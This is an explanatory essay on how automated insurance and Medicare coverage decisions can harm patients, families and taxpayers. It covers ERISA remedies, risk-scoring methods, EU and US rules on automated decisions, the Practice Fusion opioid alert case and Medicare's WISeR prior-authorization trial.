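A patient insured through a private employer can sue under ERISA, the law at issue in the Cigna case, if she loses her appeals. ERISA lets her recover the benefit the plan owed her and establish her right to future benefits, and the court may make the plan pay her lawyer. It generally doesn't compensate her for pain, lost wages or a worsened illness, and it doesn't provide punitive damages.

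State law often lets patients sue over harm caused by a coverage denial, but ERISA usually overrides it. The leading case is *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila*, decided unanimously by the US Supreme Court in 2004. Juan Davila's plan refused to pay for the painkiller his doctor had prescribed, and he said the substitute caused a severe reaction that put him in hospital. Ruby Calad's plan refused to cover a longer hospital stay after surgery, and she said complications forced her to return. Both sued under a Texas law that made insurers liable for careless coverage decisions. The court held that they could not use that law, and noted that they could have paid for the care themselves and sought reimbursement, or asked a judge to order the plan to cover it.

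Few people can pay for a hospital stay in advance or get a court order within a day. A patient who goes without care may have nothing to recover, because she never had a bill. Under ERISA, a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to cover a $350 scan can recover $350 if she pays for it herself, but possibly nothing if she skips it and her cancer goes undetected. The law makes insurers pay for typical losses but not for the rare, severe ones, which can account for most of the harm.

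The argument for these limits is that large and unpredictable damages might raise premiums or persuade some employers to stop offering health insurance, which they don't have to provide. The Supreme Court has described ERISA's remedies as a deliberate compromise for that reason. The compromise works best for mistakes that money can fix later, such as an unpaid bill for a completed test.

These limits have exceptions. ERISA doesn't cover government workers, most church employees or people who buy their own insurance, and patients can usually still sue their doctors for malpractice. ERISA also allows "equitable" remedies for a breach of fiduciary duty. A 2011 Supreme Court decision suggested that these can sometimes include money, which is one reason the remaining fiduciary claims against Cigna matter.

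Nobody knows how much harm these remedies don't cover. In a KFF survey cited by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, 24% of people with a denied claim said they had become sicker, and 26% reported significant delays in care. These are patients' own accounts, and the survey couldn't show whether the denials were wrong or had made anyone sicker.

### Patients with a false diagnosis

When an insurer collects money for a disease a patient doesn't have, she is normally not a party to the payment and may never hear of it. How much this could harm her depends on where the diagnosis is recorded. Diagnosis codes from a chart review, like those UnitedHealth and Anthem added, go to Medicare as payment data, and her doctor may never see them. An addendum of the kind Kaiser and The Villages Health used puts the diagnosis in her medical record, where the next doctor may rely on it.

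A false entry could lead a doctor to order needless tests, avoid a useful drug or attribute a new symptom to the wrong disease. It could also affect other insurance. Most health plans can't charge more for an existing illness, but life insurers can. In most states, companies that sell supplementary cover for traditional Medicare can also charge a person more, or refuse to cover them, once their first enrolment period is over. A false diagnosis from a Medicare Advantage plan could therefore make it harder for a patient to leave that plan.

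The evidence that such harm has happened is weak. The audits and settlements show that many records contained unsupported diagnoses, but auditors checked whether Medicare had overpaid and did not track what happened to the patients. Some of the diagnoses were probably correct. Others, such as an old stroke recorded as a new one, might not mislead a doctor who reads the rest of the chart.

A patient who finds a false diagnosis in her record can ask for a correction under HIPAA, the federal privacy rules. The clinic or insurer has 60 days to respond and can take another 30. It may refuse if it considers the record accurate, or if someone else created the record and is still available to correct it. If it refuses, she can add a statement of disagreement, which it must include whenever it later discloses the disputed entry. She can also complain to the government, but HIPAA doesn't let her sue.

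This right is limited because the organisation that made the entry also decides whether it was wrong. At The Villages Health, that decision could have fallen to the doctor who had accepted the added diagnosis. A correction usually leaves the original entry in place with a note attached, and copies already sent to other doctors may stay unchanged.

### Families and estates

Relatives can appeal on a patient's behalf, and if the patient dies, the estate can usually continue a claim for what the insurer owed the patient. But these claims mostly don't cover the family's own losses. A daughter who stops working to look after her father can't claim her lost wages under his plan. ERISA can also block a family from suing under state law over a death they blame on a refusal of coverage.

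The evidence here is mainly individual accounts. The families in the Lokken case describe spending savings on nursing homes and losing relatives soon after coverage ended, but UnitedHealth disputes their claims and no court has tested them. The accounts are specific enough to show how a denial could leave relatives to pay for care or provide it themselves, but not how often this happens, because lawyers chose the cases and insurers don't record what families spend or how many hours of care they provide.

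### People who pay Medicare premiums

Medicare Part B covers doctors and outpatient care, and most members pay a monthly premium for it. The law sets the standard premium at about a quarter of the average cost of Part B for older members. Medicare also uses Part B money to pay private plans. An overpayment to a plan therefore raises the premium for everyone, including people who chose traditional Medicare.

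MedPAC estimates that extra coding will cost $22 billion in 2026. If Part B bears 60% of that, and premiums cover a quarter of Part B, members pay an extra $3.3 billion. Divided among about 63 million people, that is $52 a year each, or a little over $4 a month. MedPAC thinks private plans cost $76 billion more than traditional Medicare overall, and the same calculation for that full amount gives about $180 a year each.

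People in private plans get some of this back, because the plans have to spend part of what they receive on extra benefits. People in traditional Medicare pay the higher premium and get nothing in return. There are about 29 million of them, and at $52 each they pay an extra $1.5 billion a year.

The link between overpayments and premiums is well established because it follows from how the law sets the premium, but the amount is much less certain. If the insurers' lower estimate of the coding gap is right, coding doesn't raise premiums at all, and even by MedPAC's estimate, only part of the $52 comes from false codes. Either way, a beneficiary can't check the calculation from her premium notice, and she has no practical way to appeal if she thinks someone else's diagnosis has cost her $4.

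### Taxpayers and whistleblowers

General taxes cover most of the rest of Part B, and payroll taxes pay for most of Medicare's hospital insurance. The evidence of loss is strongest for taxpayers, because Medicare measures improper payments with random samples every year and a jury put an exact figure on the loss in the Omnicare case. But a taxpayer normally can't sue to recover money the government has misspent, however large the total loss. The Supreme Court explained why in *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), when it called one taxpayer's interest in the Treasury's money "comparatively minute and indeterminable".

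Whistleblowers fill part of this gap, because one insider can sue over the whole loss and keep a share of the money recovered, even if each false claim was small. The reward depends on the total recovered, so whistleblowers have more reason to pursue large, well-documented frauds than smaller ones. They also have to know about the false claims. A case can take much of a career, and Benjamin Poehling may receive nothing for his 15-year suit against UnitedHealth.

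## How companies and laws rate the severity of an error

People who can't contest a decision depend on how carefully someone rated its risks before handing it to software. Engineers have a standard method for rating risks, and several laws contain rougher ones. Most of these ratings cover one decision at a time.

### Scoring a risk

The US military set out failure mode and effects analysis in 1949, and carmakers and hospitals now use versions of it. A team lists the ways a process can fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency, and for how likely the failure is to escape notice. It then multiplies the three:

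risk score = severity × frequency × detection.

The result ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team usually deals with the highest scores first. Insurers may not use a formal score, but Cigna made its own judgment of severity when it defended PxDx by saying the services were cheap.

The earlier hypothetical system makes 10 million decisions a year, with 100,000 errors at $40 each and 100 injuries at $500,000 each. For comparison, a hospital might use a drug pump 100,000 times a year, with one patient injured, also at a cost of $500,000. On a frequency scale long used by carmakers, one failure in 100 scores 7, one in 2,000 scores 5 and one in 100,000 scores 3. The other scores below are invented but typical.

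| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Detection | Score | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump injures a patient | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 | $0.5 million |
| Wrongful denial, rated from complaints | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 | $54 million |
| Wrongful denial, rated from a random re-review | 2 | 7 | 9 | 126 | $54 million |
| Injury after a wrongful denial, listed separately | 10 | 3 | 10 | 300 | $50 million |

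An insurer that relies on complaints would rank the pump far above the denials, although the denials cost over 100 times as much. One reason is that frequency is a rate, so a system that makes 10,000 decisions gets the same frequency score as one that makes 10 million at the same error rate. Another is that the severity scale is too narrow. A $500,000 injury is 12,500 times as costly as a $40 error, but its score can be at most ten times as high.

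Complaints distort two of the three scores. If 5% of the 100,000 wrongly denied patients complain, the insurer hears of 5,000 errors, or one in every 2,000 decisions. Because every error it knows about came from a complaint, complaints appear to catch everything, and the insurer gives detection a reassuring 3. It counts the other 95,000 errors as correct decisions. Errors that please everyone involved draw even fewer complaints. Omnicare's customers, for example, rarely had reason to complain about a drug that arrived on time.

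The usual guidance is to rate the worst plausible effect of a failure, not the typical one, so a careful team would avoid some of this. Rating the worst effect produces the table's last row, which has the highest score. The carmakers' handbook replaced the multiplication with priority tables in 2019, partly because the scores are rankings and a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4. Neither approach accounts for the number of decisions, but a team can do that by writing the expected yearly loss next to each score, as in the last column.

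### The EU's exemption for narrow tasks

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission (2026) says in draft guidelines that this class is limited to systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that qualify, such as deciding who gets public benefits.

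A provider can still exempt a system with a listed use under Article 6(3). The provider makes this declaration itself, according to the law firm Freshfields, and the system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into set categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing or influencing a person's judgment;
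- prepare for an assessment that a person will make.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption, as ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* points out. Profiling includes automated predictions about someone's health, so if nH Predict's use were on the list, a system like it could not qualify.

None of the four conditions depends on how many times the system performs the task. Omnicare's system was performing a very narrow, procedural task when it filled an empty field with 99 refills. The Act does require the Commission to consider whether a harm could affect many people before it adds a use to Annex III. But once a use is on the list, a provider can exempt a system because its task is small, even if the system performs it 50 million times a year.

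The Commission's draft guidelines would close some loopholes. Adding a person to the process would not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Freshfields adds that only a separable component with no part in the high-risk purpose could stay out of that class, so a company could not easily avoid the rules by splitting a benefits system into harmless-looking pieces. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. The guidelines aren't binding, but regulators will probably start from them.

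For private health insurance, Annex III covers "risk assessment and pricing" but doesn't mention claims. On that wording, a forecast of a customer's health is high-risk when an insurer uses it to set her premium, but apparently not when the insurer uses it to stop paying for her nursing home. The second use may also be high-risk when a private company runs a public scheme, because the Act covers systems used on behalf of public authorities to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, including healthcare.

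That provision might not have covered Michigan's MiDAS or Robodebt, although it seems written for cases like them, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. MiDAS followed fixed logic trees, Robodebt divided a year's income by the number of fortnights, and PxDx, as its creator described it, compares a code with a list. There is a good argument that none of the three is AI under the Act. The Act therefore regulates systems partly by how they work, although a patient or claimant is no better off when the mistake comes from a simple program.

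These rules don't apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to *AI Act*, a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. The EU set these later dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready.

### Significant effects on one person

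Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to simple software as well as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, and these are narrower for decisions that use health data.

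European regulators endorsed guidelines in 2018 that define an effect as significant if it is great enough to deserve attention, for instance because it lasts a long time or changes the person's circumstances. The regulators' examples include decisions that affect someone's access to credit or health services. They also noted that a decision with little effect on most people can significantly affect vulnerable people. A $350 bill that is a nuisance to a doctor like Nick van Terheyden may be as much as someone else spends on food in a month.

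This is a better test than the price of the service, but it still applies to one person at a time. If an error costs ten million people €5 each, the total is €50 million, and perhaps none of them is significantly affected. Scale matters elsewhere in the GDPR. An organisation that processes health data on a large scale must assess the risks before it starts, though it doesn't normally have to publish the assessment.

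Under the regulators' guidelines, a company can't use the word "solely" to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign everything. The review must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score when accepting or refusing customers. By the same logic, a forecast of a patient's stay could count as the decision even if a doctor signs the denial. No European court has applied this to a case like UnitedHealth's, and someone would still have to prove how strongly the doctors relied on the forecast.

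### Medicare's rule and the states' laws

American health insurance rules mostly don't depend on how serious a decision is. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. CMS told insurers in February 2024 that they may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. A suitable health professional must review any denial made on medical grounds.

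Because the rule has no severity threshold, it protects a patient with a $200 claim as well as one with a $20,000 claim. But it doesn't require insurers to measure how often their decisions are wrong, so a plan could follow the procedure every time and still have a high error rate. It also covers only private plans, so traditional Medicare's laboratory software can still refuse a ferritin test because of an unlisted code.

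California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets similar conditions for insurers that the state regulates. It applies to artificial intelligence and to any "algorithm, or other software tool", so it avoids the gap in the EU's definition. The software must consider the patient's own records and may not rely solely on group data. It also may not deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds, which only a licensed professional may do. Insurers must review the tool's performance periodically, but the law doesn't require them to publish the results.

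In 2025, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws. Nebraska's forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds. The Texas law is stricter and bars automated systems from making such a denial "wholly or partly". Nebraska's wording leaves open the question the judge faced in the Cigna case of how much a person has to do before the decision is hers. The Texas wording could cover too much, since a program that only picks out claims for a doctor to read has arguably played a part in every denial that follows.

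Many patients fall outside all of these laws. ERISA exempts self-funded employer plans from state insurance rules, and the Medicare Act overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Some federal politicians have also tried to limit state AI laws in general. The House approved a ten-year moratorium on many of them in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers unlawful. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and these statutes are harder to challenge than most because Congress has traditionally left insurance to the states.

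### The assumption that advice is low-risk

Laws and companies tend to treat advice as safer than a decision. The EU's exemption covers preparatory tasks. A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises doctors from medical device regulation, provided the doctor can independently review the reasons for the advice. The argument is that a trained person will catch a bad suggestion.

Practice Fusion, a company in San Francisco, gave doctors free software that kept patients' records and displayed alerts during visits. In 2016 the company took payments from an opioid maker to create an alert about pain. Members of the opioid maker's marketing staff helped design it. The alert prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then offered a list of treatments that included long-acting opioids, which medical guidelines did not recommend for most of those patients.

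Bloomberg reported that the alert appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. In a deferred prosecution agreement, it admitted seeking and receiving kickbacks from an opioid company. News organisations identified the opioid company as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and Purdue later pleaded guilty to charges that included making the payments.

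The alert worked as its sponsor intended, so this was corruption rather than error, and the case doesn't show how often software designed in good faith gives bad advice. It does show that a suggestion can matter even if it rarely changes a decision. The sponsor reportedly expected to gain nearly 3,000 patients from 230 million alerts, or about one patient for every 77,000 alerts. A doctor could have ignored the alert all year without noticing anything wrong, and a reviewer who watched 1,000 alerts would probably have concluded that doctors ignored it.

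According to the Justice Department, doctors who received the alert prescribed long-acting opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. The comparison doesn't prove that the alert caused the whole difference, because doctors who saw it may have treated more patients in pain. Nobody has published a count of the patients the alert harmed. But addiction and overdose are severe enough that even a few hundred extra prescriptions could have done serious harm. Rating the severity of a single alert would therefore have been misleading.

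A company can measure how much its software's advice changes doctors' behaviour by switching the advice off for a random group of doctors and comparing what they do with what the others do. Such trials are cheap to run in software, and they measure the total effect directly, even if no doctor remembers being influenced. Practice Fusion's sponsor had a commercial reason to want a larger effect, but hospitals and insurers would have reason to find out its size for the sake of safety.

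### Checks that measure the total

Random re-review is the most basic check on an automated system. Independent reviewers take a random sample of decisions, including those nobody contested, and decide them again from the full records. With a sample of 10,000, they could measure a 1% error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. If each review costs $50, the total is $500,000, or five cents per decision for a system that makes 10 million decisions.

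The reviewers should check for both wrong payments and wrong denials. Otherwise, the operator can improve its results by denying more claims if only payments are checked, or by paying every claim if only denials are. The reviewers also shouldn't see the original decision before making their own, because they may just agree with it.

Another safeguard is to let software approve requests but not deny them. Most patients get a quick answer, and staff can focus on doubtful cases. This works well where the dangerous mistake is a refusal, as with a nursing home stay. It would not have prevented Omnicare's refills or Kaiser's added diagnoses, where the harmful mistake was an approval. The rule therefore has to depend on which error hurts people, and for some drugs and tests, wrong approvals and wrong denials both do. Sending denials to a person also doesn't guarantee a thorough review, as the dispute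 over Cigna's doctors shows.

Correcting an error for everyone affected, once someone finds it, may be the most neglected check. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly denies 10,000 claims of $300 each, and 5% of patients appeal and win. An insurer that pays only those patients returns $150,000 and keeps $2.85 million. If one successful appeal obliged it to find and pay every claim the rule had wrongly denied, it would owe all $3 million, and would have as much reason to fix the rule as if everyone had appealed. This is fairly easy with software, because the operator can rerun stored claims through the corrected program. Michigan did a similar review of its fraud findings by hand, but only under outside pressure.

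Finding and refunding the people affected by an error works less well when the error isn't in a rule. If a reviewer misread one patient's chart, there is no pattern to search for. A refund also comes too late for a patient who skipped a test after a denial, though a letter telling her that the denial was wrong might prompt her to get the test.

### How rare a harm a sample can miss

Random samples are good at measuring common errors and poor at finding rare disasters. Suppose reviewers check 30,000 decisions and find no severe errors. If severe errors really occurred once in 10,000 decisions, the chance of seeing none would be

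(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 5%.

If reviewers check 30,000 decisions and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At 10 million decisions a year, that still allows up to about 1,000 severe errors annually. This limit comes from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n cases with no events.

To lower the limit to 100 a year, the reviewers would have to check 300,000 randomly chosen decisions without finding a severe error. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 30 people. The true limit would be higher, because reviewers can miss severe errors.

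Reviewers can check far fewer decisions if they sample only the kind that can cause severe harm. If 1 million of the 10 million decisions are denials, and only denials cause severe harm, checking 30,000 denials would find about as many severe harms as checking 300,000 random decisions. Reviewers would also need to follow those patients for long enough to see the outcome. Better still, researchers could link every denial to later hospital admissions and deaths instead of sampling. They would then have to separate the effect of the denial from the effect of the illness that led to the request, perhaps by comparing patients from just before and just after a coverage rule changed, who should otherwise be much alike.

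The cost of checking can exceed the harm it prevents. Having a person read all 1 million denials at $50 each would cost $50 million, almost as much as the $54 million of harm in the example. If reading them prevented half of that harm, it would cost about twice what it saved. Reading a sample of 30,000 would cost $1.5 million and would be enough to expose any common fault that follows a pattern. Sampling and repair are therefore better than universal review when errors are repetitive and each does little harm, but a $50 check seems well worth the money when a single mistake could put someone in hospital.

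Extra review also takes time, and the delay can do harm. A patient who waits three days for a doctor to sign a valid request spends three more days in pain. Automated approval avoids that delay for most people, which is a strong reason not to require human review of every decision.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

Several of these ideas are now being tested in WISeR, an experiment with prior authorization in traditional Medicare that began in January 2026. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and applies to services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) lists a separate company for each state.

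A doctor can ask the company for approval first, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets out these safeguards. The companies aim to approve requests automatically where possible, but a clinician must review every refusal. The companies should normally answer within three days. A doctor may resubmit a refused request any number of times, at the company's expense, and CMS audits the companies' decisions. CMS also planned to exempt doctors with a good record, for which PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* gives a threshold of 90% of requests approved.

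However, the companies earn a share of the money that Medicare doesn't spend, up to 20% according to allegations reported in Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. CMS lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores, but only by 5% to 10%, according to internal records obtained by the digital-rights group EFF.

Suppose a company earns $150 for each refusal that stands and correctly refuses 10,000 requests, for a total of $1.5 million. A 10% cut for inaccuracy would cost it $150,000. About 1,100 wrongful refusals would earn that back, and any more would be profit. CMS can also expel an inaccurate company, which may be a stronger deterrent, and it pays nothing for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal. But the appeal is against a denied claim, so a patient who gives up on the treatment after a refusal has nothing to appeal, and the company keeps its fee.

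The best evidence so far is a *JAMA* study that used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not fall, so WISeR probably caused the drop.

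The reduction in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the reduction in other services went from 21% to 18%. If all the missing injections had been unnecessary, the reduction would probably have lasted. Because it shrank, some of it seems to have come from paperwork and delay, and some patients may have had their January injection in April. Doctors may also have learned what to write on the form. Hannah Neprash, the study's lead author, said the study couldn't show whether the missed care was wasteful or necessary, as quoted in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

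In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. If software made all the initial decisions, physicians approved 58% of the requests it had not approved. That would be good evidence that the physicians' review changed many outcomes and that the software was a poor guide to which requests to turn down. The Medicare Policy Initiative warns that the figures come from a short period in one state. Private Medicare plans approve more than 92% of requests, but those requests cover a much wider range of care.

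Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more than it approved. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. If it did, doctors there had to file the paperwork but faced no refusals, so researchers could compare Ohio with the other states to separate the effect of the forms from the effect of the decisions.

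Much of the documented trouble has been administrative and has had little to do with AI or human judgment. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. In Arizona, the company had sent no decision letters at all. In Ohio, Innovaccer missed an extended deadline of 5 February to get its website working. The companies that replied blamed a rushed start, and Hanson notes that the letters don't show whether patients lost care they needed.

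Hospitals and patients have described the effects of the delays. At the University of Washington's hospitals, urgent approvals went from taking one day to taking 15 to 20, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office. An Oklahoma patient drove ten hours over two trips to get one spinal injection, PYMNTS reports. Doctors in Ohio wrote to CMS about patients crying in pain while they waited. These accounts show that a delay can hurt a patient even when the treatment is eventually approved, a harm that a count of wrongful refusals would miss. They don't show how common such delays are, because people with bad experiences are more likely to fill in a feedback form, and Cantwell is a Democrat in a dispute that has split along party lines.

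The benefit of a fast automated decision also depends on what it replaces. A same-day answer from software is an improvement for a doctor who already has to ask a private insurer for approval, but doctors in traditional Medicare mostly didn't have to ask. WISeR's delays are therefore justified only if it prevents enough useless or harmful treatment, and it may well prevent some. Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center think the trial could save Medicare money. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicted a modest effect in the first year, because most of the spending and its growth came from skin substitutes, whose main problem was their price.

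The error rate is missing here too. In June 2026 members of Congress asked CMS for the share of refusals that doctors appealed, the share overturned and the share that Medicare later paid anyway, according to a letter from Representative DelBene's office (2026). Those numbers would help, but they have the same weakness as all appeal statistics. Independent doctors could estimate the error rate well by reviewing 400 randomly chosen refusals, which would take about 133 hours at 20 minutes each.

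CMS may not have long to arrange it. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR, but a House committee had already approved a bill that would cut off its funding. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December 2026. If the trial survives, it could expand to cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, which a 2025 planning document lists as possible additions. A wrong or late answer about any of those could do far more harm than a postponed injection.
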